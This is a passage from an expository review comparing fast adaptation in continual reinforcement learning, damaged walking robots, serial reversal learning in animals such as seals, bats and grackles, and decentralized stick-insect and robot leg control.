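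Loss of plasticity is often not the main obstacle in reinforcement learning. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation, a method for preserving plasticity, generally did no better than a standard algorithm in simulated movement tasks, and suggests that stability was the limiting factor. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder of three tasks, but in the most difficult noisy conditions the main problem was unstable value learning.

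Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten successive sets of tasks in a grid world, where the agents combined objects to make a target object. With 16 room layouts and 16 recipe structures per set, success at the end of a set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the last. With 256 of each, success reached only 81% on the last set, but success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% without further practice on it, the opposite of forgetting. None of the usual remedies (continual backpropagation, replay and a different network architecture) restored learning on new sets. This is a problem for agents that must keep learning, because varied training is the standard defence against shortcuts. Seth and colleagues suspect that a bias towards early experience is the cause but have not tested this.

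### Relearning on robots

Relearning can still work well after a single change. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, then disabled a leg, moved the goals or made the floor slippery. Most of their systems updated their weights after every step and stored no past experience. The table gives the best success rate, then the average, in percent, over the next 1.5 million steps.

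| Method | Broken leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relearning | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, updating in batches | 41 / 11 | 6 / 1 | under 1 / 0 |
| Every step, with Adam | 19 / 8 | 11 / 3 | 3 / under 1 |
| Every step, with limited update size | 97 / 75 | 66 / 18 | 37 / 10 |
| The same, with continual backpropagation | 92 / 70 | 60 / 25 | 34 / 15 |
| The same, with layer normalization | 86 / 54 | 85 / 44 | 68 / 28 |

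Limiting the size of updates made the largest difference. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals within each layer, helped more than continual backpropagation in two of the three cases, but that system also started from different pretrained weights. The best results overstate performance in use, because each is the highest of about 150 tests during relearning, and a robot in use would need a way to detect when to stop. When a robot arm had to push a cube to a new place, the best system reached 78% and then fell to around 20%. Relearning would also be slow, since 1.5 million steps would take more than eight hours at 50 decisions a second, the rate of Gravina and colleagues' walking robot.

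A learned model of the world can shorten this considerably. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains its policy mostly on experience simulated by such a model. The system compares the model's predictions for the next 15 steps with what then happens. If the error in predicted observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the system starts relearning, using only data from after the change.

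Domberg and Schildbach trained a one-tenth-scale car in simulation for 10 million steps, then put the policy on the real car, which drove jerkily and crashed. With further training, driving stabilised after about 10,000 steps (8 minutes at 20 decisions a second), and reward returned to the simulated level after about 40,000 (33 minutes). They then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. Reward dropped by about 20%, and within roughly 10,000 steps the car had learned to drive a little slower and avoid skidding.

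The inference that the time needed is proportional to the size of the change rests on two changes to one car, which aren't enough to establish it. The method also failed in one run with a simulated four-legged robot that had a weakened hind leg. In the other runs, the robot walked steadily again after about four minutes on average.

Eight minutes is a small fraction of the original training time and falls within the loose time scales that Schilling and colleagues allowed for fluid adaptivity. But it is much slower than the 0.05 seconds in which Zhong and colleagues' controller identifies a failed joint, and the car spent part of that time losing control. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement-learning agent has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. A model car can survive repeated crashes, but a 68 kg walking robot might break before it learns to stay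 upright. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that a damaged inspection robot in a factory should relearn only enough to reach a safe place, while a rover stuck on another planet may have to keep trying regardless of the strain.

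## How animals adjust when the rules change

The model car needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to socks on its rear wheels. A trained harbour seal has adjusted to a rule change after one mistake. The seal's problem was much easier, because it had only two options and had already practised switching between them. But this kind of task, called reversal learning, was one of the two main examples of animal flexibility in the 2019 paper by Schilling and colleagues, so it matters how common quick switching is and how much practice it takes.

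### Learning to learn

In serial reversal learning, the experimenter repeatedly swaps the rewarded and unrewarded options. An animal might first learn that the left of two targets brings food. Each time it meets a set standard, often 80% correct choices, the food switches to the other target. Almost every species takes longer to learn the first reversal than the original task, according to Dorschner, Hernandez Salazar and Laska (2024), in *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi*.

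The later reversals are more informative. An animal that only relearned the values each time would gain nothing from earlier reversals, and might even slow down, because both targets would end up with the same mixed record of reward. If an animal makes fewer errors from one reversal to the next, it has probably learned something about the task as a whole, which psychologists call learning to learn.

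Because no cue signals the swap, an animal can normally do no better than one error per reversal. If one target is always rewarded and the other never is, that single error is enough to show that the targets have swapped. An animal can make full use of it by following a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a choice that was rewarded and switching after one that wasn't.

*The development of FEDUPP* (Yao, Libster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how closely mice follow this rule. The mice get food by poking their noses into one of two ports, which swap roles after every 25 pellets. Software calculates how often a mouse stays with the same port after a win and how often it shifts after a loss. A mouse that stayed after 95% of wins but shifted after only 40% of losses would be making most of its errors by returning to a port that had just given it no food.

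The idea of learning to learn goes back to Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1940s. Harlow's monkeys chose between two objects, such as a cube and a cylinder, one of which always led to food. After a block of trials, a new pair replaced the old one. The first choice between new objects is a guess, so the second shows whether the monkey has learned from the result. Accuracy on the second choice rose from about 65% on early pairs to about 98% on later ones, according to *Macphail (1987) Revisited*.

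Harlow said the monkeys had acquired a learning set, which *Structure learning in action* explains as knowledge of how the task is built. The monkeys had learned that only one object in each pair was rewarded, so when they were given two objects they had never seen, they only had to find out which one it was. Serial reversal learning, by contrast, uses the same two options throughout, so an animal may improve without learning anything it could use elsewhere.

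### Bats, grackles, rats and gerbils

In *Serial reversal learning in nectar-feeding bats*, Chidambaram, Wintergerst and colleagues (2024) gave each of 14 wild-caught bats two artificial flowers, only one of which supplied nectar. The flowers swapped roles after every 50 visits, five times a night. By the end of the first 50 visits, the bats went to the rewarding flower 99% of the time. In the ten visits after the first swap, they chose the newly rewarding flower only 14% of the time. A win-stay, lose-shift strategy, which switches flowers after any unrewarded visit, would have chosen it 90% of the time.

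The bats gave up the empty flower sooner with each reversal that night, but they did not improve further over the next two nights and never reached win-stay, lose-shift. Chidambaram and colleagues don't regard the remaining persistence as a simple mistake, since real flowers change less predictably than the ones in the experiment. The bats also made about a tenth of their visits to six other flowers that had not rewarded them since the first night of training. These visits were useless in the cage, but in the wild they could reveal a new source of food, much as Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut by checking moves it had not tried recently.

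Lukas, McCune and colleagues (2024) analysed tests in which wild-caught great-tailed grackles looked for food in a light grey or dark grey tube (*Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve their behavioral flexibility*). The food changed tubes once a bird had chosen correctly in 17 of its last 20 trials. Eight birds went through repeated reversals, and the median number of trials before they reached this criterion fell from 75 on the first reversal to 40 on the last.

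The rule for ending the experiment exaggerates this improvement. A bird finished once it completed two consecutive reversals in 50 trials or fewer, so even a bird whose speed varied at random would eventually have finished with two fast reversals. *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts to validate measures* (McCune, Blaisdell and colleagues, 2023) reports results for nine birds that each went through 6 to 11 reversals, and one of the birds, Memela, never got faster.

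Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving every animal the same number of trials. The psychologist Egon Brunswik did so with 48 rats in a T-shaped maze, reversing the rewarded arm after 24 trials, then after 16, and then after every 8. *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* reports that the rats needed fewer trials to adjust to the later reversals.

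In *Reversal Learning in Humans and Gerbils* (Jarvers, Brosch and colleagues, 2016), gerbils heard tones that either rose or fell in pitch. After one kind of tone they had to cross to the other half of a box within six seconds to avoid a mild shock, and after the other kind they could stay. Of 18 gerbils, 15 learned the task and both reversals, and they learned the second reversal faster than the first. But that reversal restored the original rule, so the gerbils may simply have remembered it. People also adjusted faster to the second reversal in a similar test with sounds and buttons, though each reversal in that test followed a 20-second pause, which could have served as a hint.

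### Monkeys, octopuses and seals

Dorschner and colleagues tested 12 spider monkeys in 80 sessions of ten trials each. The monkeys chose between two boxes, one marked with a white card and the other with a black card. They needed 17.7 sessions on average to learn the original task and 25.8 to learn the first reversal. All 12 completed the first reversal, nine the second, six the third, two the fourth and one the fifth.

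The average number of sessions per reversal fell as the test went on, and Dorschner and colleagues conclude that the monkeys were learning to learn. However, the slow learners had used up their 80 sessions before the later reversals, so they don't appear in those averages. The average would have fallen somewhat even if no monkey had become faster.

Octopuses differed from one another even more. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, trained four of them to choose between two shapes on a screen. One animal made 21 errors on the original task and then 305, 93, 90 and 28 on four successive reversals, a clear case of learning to learn. Another completed only one reversal. The other two never completed the first, although one of them had 1,463 trials on it.

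The same animal can succeed or fail depending on the cue. In *Serial visual reversal learning in harbor seals (Phoca vitulina)* (Erdsack, Dehnhardt and Hanke, 2022), four seals had to choose between a horizontal and a vertical bar. One seal completed 37 reversals, but its performance fluctuated throughout and it never made fewer than six errors. Two seals completed two reversals each, though one of them left the experiment early for unrelated reasons. The fourth, Moe, had not completed the first reversal after 3,600 trials.

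In *Well-developed spatial reversal learning abilities in harbor seals (Phoca vitulina)*, Niesterok, Martin and colleagues (2022) later tested Moe and another seal on location, having them choose between identical targets on the left and right. Moe, the better of the two, learned the original task with 20 errors, compared with 1,343 for the bars, and completed 18 reversals, three of them with only one error.

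Moe then faced several reversals in a session, each after a run of 10 to 25 correct choices. Niesterok and colleagues counted the errors in 43 of these reversals. In 18 of them Moe made a single error, always at the start, as win-stay, lose-shift predicts. In 23 it made two or more errors, and in the other two it happened to choose the new side at once.

Niesterok and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A seal choosing between shapes has to ignore which side each shape is on, a distraction that is absent when it chooses between locations. Seals also depend on a sense of place to find their way at sea, often in dark or cloudy water. Moe had three more years of experience by the second test, but that is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 1,343 errors versus 20.

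These results make it risky to rank species. Dorschner and colleagues point out that their monkeys learned the original discrimination in about 177 trials, compared with about 500 for harbour seals. But the seals' figure comes from the test with bars. When the task was to choose a location, the seals Sam and Moe needed only 60 and 90 trials, although they had to meet an easier standard than the monkeys did. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes the more general objection that species may score differently on such tests because they differ in what they perceive, how they have to respond or how much they want the reward, rather than in intelligence.

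### Inferring that the rule has switched

One explanation for one-error reversals is that a practised animal uses its wins and losses to infer which of two rules currently applies, rather than relearning the value of each option. This strategy is a simple form of model-based control.

Suppose one of two levers pays on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and the levers have a 5% chance of swapping between one trial and the next. An agent that knows this is 95% confident that lever A is currently the better one. It presses A and gets nothing. Such a loss has a probability of 0.2 if A is the better lever and 0.8 if it is the worse one. If $b$ is the agent's belief that A is better, then after the loss it becomes

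$$b'=\frac{0.2\,b}{0.2\,b+0.8\,(1-b)}$$

With $b=0.95$, this gives 0.83. The agent then allows for a swap before the next trial:

$$b_{\text{next}}=0.95\,b'+0.05\,(1-b')$$

The belief falls to 0.79, then to 0.49 after a second loss. The agent now estimates that B is slightly more likely to be the better lever, so it switches.

A value learner in the same position starts with a value of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With a learning rate of 0.1, each loss reduces the value of A by 10%, while the value of B stays at 0.2 because the learner isn't choosing it.

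| Losses in a row on A | Belief that A is better | Learned value of A (B stays at 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.49: switches | 0.65 |
| 13 | | 0.203 |
| 14 | | 0.183: switches |

The value learner would therefore switch after 14 losses in a row. But pressing A still wins on 20% of trials after the swap, so the chance that the first 14 presses all lose is only about 4%. Every win raises A's value again, so a learner that always chose the higher value would usually take longer than 14 trials to switch.

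The inferring agent is faster because it treats the levers as linked, so a loss on A is also evidence for B. But it sometimes switches when nothing has changed, since even the better lever fails twice in a row 4% of the time. It loses little reward this way, because if B then fails once, the agent's belief in A rises to 0.76 and it switches back.

An animal can reason this way only if it has learned that the options are linked and roughly how often they swap. This would explain why animals improve over a series of reversals. If the agent expected a swap on only one trial in 1,000 and started 99.9% confident in A, it would need five losses to stop favoring A. If the better lever always gave a reward, a single loss would prove that the levers had swapped, and the agent would follow win-stay, lose-shift.

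Fast switching alone doesn't show that an animal is making inferences, however. A value learner with a learning rate of 0.6 would also leave lever A after two losses, because A's value would fall from 0.8 to 0.32 and then to 0.13. Lukas and colleagues explain the grackles' improvement in a similar way. They fitted the birds' choices with a model that has two adjustable numbers. One is the updating rate, which corresponds to the learning rate above. The other, $\lambda$, is the bird's sensitivity to what it has learned:

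$$P(\text{choose A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(V_A-V_B)}}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the learned values of the two tubes. During the series of reversals, the estimated updating rate more than doubled and the sensitivity fell by about a third. If the values differ by 0.5, a fall in $\lambda$ from 6 to 4 raises the share of choices that go to the less valued tube from about 5% to 12%. A bird that explores more will find the food sooner after it moves.

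Logan, Lukas and colleagues found in *Behavioral flexibility is manipulable and it improves flexibility and innovativeness* that the birds kept to one learning strategy in all their reversals, so there was no sign that they had discovered a rule partway through. The model's fit doesn't rule out inference, though, because an agent that had come to expect frequent reversals would also appear to have a higher updating rate.

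Jarvers and colleagues propose a mechanism between the two. Their simulated brain contains several small "expert" networks and a controller. When rewards suddenly fall short of what the active expert predicts, the controller switches to another, which preserves what the first one learned until its rule returns. In simulations, this system learned the second reversal faster than the first, as the gerbils did. A single network without the controller did not, because it had to overwrite the old rule each time. But both versions learned the first reversal faster than the original task, the opposite of what most animals do.

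Niesterok and colleagues describe tests in which the reversal always comes in the middle of a session. Macaques, rats and keas (a New Zealand parrot) change their choice only after the first error, but pigeons start to change before the reversal, apparently because they judge how much time has passed. Niesterok and colleagues varied the number of correct choices before each reversal to keep Moe from anticipating it.

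They also tried announcing the reversals with a bicycle bell. The bell signaled only that the rule had changed, so Moe had to remember which side had been rewarded. Moe failed to learn this over 78 reversals, but learned it in about 60 more after the bell was moved to a different moment. Moe then made no errors in 25 of the last 38 reversals. After long training, the seal could thus use a warning to avoid even the one error that an unannounced reversal normally causes.

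### What happens in the brain

Durstewitz and colleagues review four mechanisms that could support such rapid changes. The best documented is a sudden shift in the pattern of activity across many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and following rules. Recordings show that this shift can occur at about the same time as an animal's performance jumps. It happens when an animal masters a new rule, and when it gives up an old one and starts to explore. The recordings don't establish that the shift causes the change in behaviour. Averaging over a group can also hide such jumps, because if ten animals each switched suddenly but on different trials, their average performance would rise smoothly.

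The shifts may be explained by attractors, which are states that a system settles into and returns to after a small disturbance, like a ball in a bowl. A brain network could have one attractor for each rule, and a small change in its connections could make one disappear, so that activity jumped to the other. Alternatively, the network could have a continuous row of stable states. Each win would move its activity a little way along the row and each loss would move it back, so its position would record which option had recently been rewarded. The animal could then change its choices without any change in its synapses, the connections between neurons, just as a policy with frozen weights can adapt through its memory.

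There is good evidence that the brain uses stable states of this kind for simpler purposes, such as holding the eyes in position and tracking which way the head is facing. In rats, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal lobe, slows as the animal reaches a decision, as one version of the theory predicts. But the idea that animals switch between rules in this way is still a conjecture.

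Some synapses can also change very fast. Certain neurons in the hippocampus, a region needed for memory of places and events, respond when an animal is in a particular spot. Such a neuron can acquire a lasting response to a place after one or a few visits, through a process that takes seconds. Computer models show that this kind of plasticity could store associations that are hard to overwrite. Durstewitz and colleagues raise the possibility that it also updates an animal's knowledge of a task after a few examples. If they are right, part of what looks like inference in a reversal test may be very fast relearning.

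The fourth mechanism is a division of labour between fast and slow memory. In this theory, the hippocampus records each day's events quickly, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, absorbs them gradually during sleep without losing what it already holds. Researchers have observed that sequences of hippocampal activity recur in compressed form during sleep. It is harder to show that this replay protects old knowledge from being overwritten. Replay during sleep is too slow to explain how a seal changes sides after one error, but it might help an animal keep both rules available from one day to the next.

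### New learning or a choice among practised rules

In animals, relearning is hard to tell apart from the use of memory. Durstewitz and colleagues point out that which mechanism an animal uses may depend on whether it is learning a rule for the first time or returning to one it knows. They also write that animals rarely need thousands of repetitions to learn even a completely new rule, and that a couple of trials are often enough.

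The first reversal is the best check on that claim, because the animal hasn't yet practised switching. Grackles needed a median of 75 trials to make the first switch, and spider monkeys needed an average of 258. One octopus needed 580, and Moe had not learned to switch between the bars after 3,600. Only the bats switched within about 20 visits, but Chidambaram and colleagues had already trained them to alternate between their two flowers. Animals switched after one or two errors only after practising both rules many times.

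Most of the fastest reversals therefore look like a choice between stored rules. Extinction experiments, in which a response stops bringing a reward, show that animals keep old rules. Durstewitz and colleagues report that the animal suppresses the response without forgetting it, and resumes it quickly once the reward returns. This is an advantage over a network that has overwritten an old skill and must relearn it. But if fluid adaptivity means adjusting quickly to something new, late reversals don't qualify because the rule is no longer new, and a typical first reversal is too slow.

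Harlow's monkeys come closer to meeting both, since they needed only one trial with objects they had never seen, although the rule was always the same. The researchers also tested the grackles with puzzle boxes that opened in several ways. On one box, a bird could get food by reaching through a window, turning a shovel, pulling a string or pushing a stick. Once the bird had mastered one method, the researchers disabled that method and waited for the bird to try another.

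Lukas and colleagues report that birds trained on repeated reversals switched methods faster and discovered more methods than birds that had experienced only one. Choosing between grey tubes had taught them nothing about windows or strings, so they must have carried over something more general, such as a readiness to abandon a method that has stopped working. It is less clear what they carried over, because Lukas and colleagues expected the birds with high updating rates and low sensitivities to do best on the boxes, but birds with extreme values in either direction solved more of the options.

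## Adjusting to a changed body or changed ground: insects and walking robots

An animal that loses a leg has to adjust without the practice that made late reversals so fast. Schilling and colleagues (2019) used six-legged walking as their other main example. It involves both sudden changes, such as an injury, and constant small ones, such as those met while climbing through a bush.

### How a stick insect walks

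A stick insect has at least three movable joints in each leg, or 18 in all. According to *Decentralized control of insect walking* (Schilling and Cruse, 2020), 12 of these are redundant, so the insect can make the same movement in many ways and its nervous system has to select one.

Each leg alternates between stance, in which the foot is on the ground and pushes the body along, and swing, in which the leg lifts and moves to the start of its next step. In Walknet, a computer model of stick-insect walking, each leg has its own controller. The leg lifts when it reaches a point near the end of its range, and stance begins again when the foot touches the ground. A few rules shift these points according to what the neighbouring legs are doing. Biologists worked out the rules from behavioural experiments, some on slippery surfaces, where the legs could not push or pull on one another through the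 ground.

| Rule | Situation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leg is in the air | The leg in front of it stays down |
| 2 | A leg has just come down | The leg in front of it, or opposite, lifts more readily |
| 3 | A leg in stance reaches a certain position | The leg behind it, or opposite, lifts sooner |
| 4 | A leg is about to come down | It aims for the foot of the leg in front |
| 5 | A leg carries more load | Neighbouring legs push harder |
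| 6 | A leg treads on the foot in front | It takes a short step back |

The legs also coordinate through the body. When the other legs push the body forwards, they bend the joints of any leg on the ground. In one version of Walknet, two joints of each leg on the ground continue whatever movement the body imposes on them, while the third keeps the body at the right height. All the legs then push together without a controller calculating the movement of all 18 joints.

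Gaits emerge from these interactions without being stored. A swing takes roughly the same time at most walking speeds, while stance gets shorter as the insect speeds up. The average number of legs on the ground is

$$6\times\frac{T_{\text{stance}}}{T_{\text{stance}}+T_{\text{swing}}}$$

If a swing takes 0.25 seconds, a stance of 1.25 seconds keeps five legs on the ground on average, 0.5 seconds keeps four, and 0.25 seconds keeps three. Biologists call these patterns the wave, tetrapod and tripod gaits, but insects move smoothly from one to the next, unlike a horse, which switches abruptly from a trot to a gallop.

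Researchers disagree about where the rhythm comes from. Most assume that circuits in the nervous system generate it and that signals from the legs only adjust it. In the 2020 model, a successor to Walknet, signals from the legs drive the rhythm. Schilling and Cruse point out that when experimenters cut off these signals, the nerves of neighbouring legs on the same side usually fire together, although those legs alternate in walking. They accept that an internal rhythm may take over in fast running. A cockroach taking ten steps a second has only 100 milliseconds per step, and its fastest reflex takes 16 to 20 of them.

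### Missing footholds, curves and lost legs

A stick insect that steps into a hole waves the leg until the foot finds a foothold. The legs behind then aim for the same foothold, so they don't need to search. On stairs, the insects also take short steps, mostly near the edges. *Insects Use Two Distinct Classes of Steps during Unrestrained Locomotion* interprets these as corrections after a foot gets a poor hold, perhaps because the load on the leg has not risen enough. A version of Walknet that can search and take short steps crosses gaps as wide as its body length, about twice the length of its normal step.

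Local reflexes can also misfire. If the middle leg treads on the front foot during forward walking, rule 6 moves it back, out of the way. When experimenters touched the front foot of an insect walking backwards, the same reflex moved the middle leg forwards, towards the foot it was supposed to avoid. Other reflexes depend on what the leg is doing. A leg that hits an obstacle in mid-swing pulls back and lifts over it, but the same contact during stance has no such effect. Schilling and Cruse (2023) addressed four groups of context-dependent reflexes between the joints of a single leg in *neuroWalknet, a controller for hexapod walking allowing for context dependent behavior*.

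Curves are harder to explain. In a tight turn, the hind leg on the inside may stand still as a pivot while the others step around it. Early versions of Walknet turned by moving the legs faster on one side, but could not step sideways as insects do. In 2013, *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking* still listed as an open question how a turning insect determines where each step begins and ends. An extension by Rosano and Webb reproduced turns quite well. In it, the front legs pull towards the goal, the middle legs move the body sideways and the hind legs rotate it.

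Intact stick insects use both tripod and tetrapod gaits. *Effects of functional decoupling of a leg* summarizes two sets of experiments in which stick insects that had lost any one leg used almost only tetrapod or wave gaits, if their steps were coordinated at all. Crickets that lost both middle legs also changed their gait, to a trot. Owaki and colleagues cite earlier evidence that part of this coordination comes from networks distributed among the nerve centres of the thorax, close to the legs.

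Harvestmen, eight-legged relatives of spiders, normally walk on six legs and use the second pair as feelers. *Rapid recovery of locomotor performance after leg loss in harvestmen* reports that animals missing a front leg immediately began to walk on the neighboring feeler, which restored their original pattern of steps. In animals that had lost the front and third legs on one side, the feeler on that side replaced the third leg. Because the change was immediate, the animals had little time for trial and error. This finding concerns which legs they used, not how well they walked.

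Walknet copes with the loss of up to two legs, in most cases with its rules unchanged. But the rules link neighbouring legs, so losing a middle leg disconnects the front and hind legs on that side. The modellers had to add a direct link between them, which biologists had already proposed in insects.

The model's resemblance to insects is partly built in, because its makers set the parameters by hand or fitted them to insect data. They also tested some of its parts only in isolation. The model's success in most cases of leg loss is stronger evidence for local control, because the same rules produce both normal walking and the new pattern.

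### Searching a map of gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, took a different approach, in work that *Nature* published the following year. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers set the rhythm of its joints. When they applied a standard search method directly to these 36 numbers, it found no gait that worked. They therefore prepared a map of gaits in advance, using a simulation of the intact robot and an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which works as follows:

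1. Describe each gait by the share of time that each of the six legs spends on the ground. With five levels per leg (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), this gives $5^6$ = 15,625 cells.
2. Simulate some random gaits, and store each in its cell together with its speed.
3. Pick a stored gait, change its 36 numbers slightly at random, simulate the result and find the cell it belongs to.
4. Keep the new gait if the cell is empty or if it is faster than the gait already there. Then return to step 3.

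After millions of gaits had been simulated, the map held about 13,000 of them, filling 83% of its cells. A gait competes only with others that use the legs in the same way. A slow gait that hardly uses the left middle leg therefore stays in the map, and it may be the best one left if that leg breaks. An ordinary optimiser would have discarded it in favour of the fastest gait overall.

When the real robot notices that it has slowed down, it starts to test gaits from the map. Each test also changes the predictions for similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the update after the first test is

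$$\hat v_{\text{new}}(x)=\hat v(x)+\rho(x,a)\,\big[v(a)-\hat v(a)\big]$$

Here $\hat v(x)$ is the speed the map predicts for gait $x$, $v(a)$ is the measured speed of the tested gait $a$, and $\rho$ is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the map predicts 0.32 metres per second for gait A, 0.31 for a close variant of A, and 0.25 for a very different gait, B. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, which is 0.27 less than predicted. If the variant's similarity to A is 0.9, its prediction falls to 0.07. If B's is 0.1, its prediction falls only to 0.22, so the robot tries B next. One failed test has sharply lowered the predictions for all gaits that closely resemble A. The real system also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain. It stops testing when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed predicted in the map.

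Cully and colleagues ran 240 trials of this procedure on the robot, 40 in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speed after the search with the speed of a standard hand-designed tripod gait.

| Condition | Tripod gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
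| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the median search took 66 seconds and eight tests, but one in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. With one leg missing, the robot regained about two thirds of its undamaged speed. A robot arm with eight joints recovered from 14 kinds of damage, usually within 30 seconds.

The hand-designed gait makes no adjustments, so these figures don't show how the method compares with other adaptive controllers. But the simulator contained only an intact robot, so every injury was new to the system. That makes the result a better example of fluid adaptivity than a controller trained on the faults it later meets. The method is slower, however, than Zhong and colleagues' controller, which trained with weakened motors and identifies a failed joint almost at once.

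Cully and colleagues compare their robot to an injured animal that tries out different ways of limping. The comparison may suit some injuries, but the harvestmen apparently found a replacement leg without trying out alternatives.

### Sudden change and constant change

In 2019, Schilling and colleagues objected that a fixed repertoire of gaits suits a single lasting change better than constant change. The recovery times support this. Eight tests in 66 seconds is about eight seconds per test. If the ground changed every few seconds, each result would be out of date before the robot could use it, and the map would soon mix measurements from different surfaces. A stored gait is also a fixed cycle, and none of its 36 numbers makes a leg search when its foot misses the ground.

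Their own evidence is weaker. Their footfall diagram of a walker in a curve, citing *A hexapod walker using a heterarchical architecture for action selection*, shows that contact times change during a turn, but not that a map of gaits fails to produce a turn. Cully and colleagues used contact times only to sort the gaits, and they let the designer choose what to sort by. They also got similar results with six descriptions picked at random from 63. A map sorted by turning rate might handle curves well enough, but the 2019 paper includes no test of this.

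As an alternative, the paper proposes modules that learn separately and act at the same time, so that flexible behaviour emerges from their interaction. The idea that reinforcement learning could produce such a controller, and that the controller would cope better with unfamiliar conditions, was only a suggestion in 2019. Members of the same group have since tested it in three simulation studies.

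### Training one network per leg

In *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Distributed and Adaptive Locomotion Controller*, Schilling, Konen and colleagues (2020) simulated a six-legged robot with three joints per leg. In the decentralised version, each leg had its own network, which controlled that leg's three joints using information about the leg, its two neighbours and the tilt of the body. In the baseline, a single network received all the information and controlled all 18 joints. The researchers trained each version 15 times by proximal policy optimization, with speed as the reward.

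On flat ground, the decentralised controllers reached an average score of 657, compared with 547 for the single network. They passed the single network's final average in less than half the training time. However, the best individual controller was a single network, which scored 770.

The researchers then tested the same controllers on uneven ground not used in training, with bumps up to 10 centimetres high. The decentralised controllers scored 398 and the single networks 334, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Both scored about 39% lower than on flat ground, so decentralised control had improved walking in general without making it less sensitive to the change. Most of the loss came from the ground being harder to walk on, since even decentralised controllers trained on it scored only 424. Schilling and colleagues had expected an advantage on new ground but could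 not show one. They suspect the cause was rewarding speed alone, because fast-running insects also rely less on their senses.

The second study, *Decentralized control and local information* (Schilling, Melnik and colleagues, 2021), compared eight controller designs on a simulated four-legged robot. They ranged from a single network to four networks that each received only information from their own leg and a few facts about the whole body. On flat ground, all eight eventually performed about equally well, but the single network needed three to eight times as much training to get there. It often got stuck standing still for a long time, which avoided the penalty for effort.

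Much of this advantage came from the way the researchers divided the reward. They penalized each leg's network only for that leg's effort, which made it easier for the network to learn which movements were wasteful. When the researchers gave every network the same overall reward, the networks that received information only from their own leg still learned fast. Those that also received information from both neighbours did slightly worse on average than the single network. Enlarging the single network made it perform worse, so size does not explain the difference.

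In a later experiment, the researchers trained four of the designs at two target speeds on ground that became gradually more uneven, then tested them on bumpier ground than any used in training. The table gives the average scores at the higher speed. A robot that always kept to the target speed without any effort would score 1,000.

| Design | Uneven ground, as in training | Bumpier ground, new |
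|---|---|---|
| One network for all legs | 327 | 126 |
| One network per side | 555 | 166 |
| One per leg, own leg only | 515 | 148 |
| One per leg, with both neighbours | 548 | 274 |

The single network has the smallest gap between the two columns, but only because it performed so poorly to begin with. On new ground, the networks with information from both neighbours did best and used the least energy for the distance covered. At the lower speed, the differences were smaller, and one network per side did slightly better (351 against 343). As in insects, some exchange between neighbouring legs seems to matter on rough ground, while information from the diagonally opposite leg adds little.

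These policies had frozen weights and no memory except of their last motor commands, so they reacted to each bump without learning from it how to handle the next. They therefore succeeded mainly because they were robust, and the new ground was a harder version of the ground they had trained on.

Zai El Amri, Hermes and Schilling (2022), in *Hierarchical Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture for a Simulated Four-Legged Agent*, added a higher level that steers the leg controllers towards a goal. They first trained the robot to walk to random targets with continuous feedback, then froze the leg controllers and trained a new higher level that received a reward only when the robot reached the target. A single higher-level network directing four leg networks succeeded in 99.6% of trials on flat ground and 75% on new, bumpy ground. With one network on each level, the success rates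 were 45% and 35%. When each leg also had its own higher-level network, they were 82% and 54%. Some decisions, such as where to go, therefore seem better made by one network than divided among the legs.

The advantage on new ground depended on the task. In the original task with continuous feedback, the design with one higher-level network and four leg networks succeeded in 83% of trials on bumpy ground, and the design with one network on each level succeeded in 84%. In a maze, four leg networks without a higher level never reached the goal, even after training on the first task. A single network that had also trained on the first task reached the goal in 17% of trials on flat ground, and the best two-level design reached it in 50%.

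None of the three studies tested the loss of a leg, which Walknet's local rules handled well. Zai El Amri and colleagues leave leg failures and real robots to future work. They also describe an earlier system by Huang and colleagues in which copies of one network each control a single motor and exchange messages. It coped with various changes to the body but needed long training and a lot of computing power. Robots can also handle a damaged leg without a separate controller for each leg. Gravina and colleagues' robot adjusts to failing motors with a single policy and a very short memory, and other engineers give a single network a much longer memory.

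## Where animal adaptivity comes from and where it fails

Engineers wrote Walknet's rules by hand, and reinforcement learning set the weights of the later leg networks. A stick insect inherits most of its equivalent control system, because natural selection has acted on walking insects for hundreds of millions of years. Other animals have to learn much more during their lives, and biologists have tried to work out when the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks.

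### When learning pays

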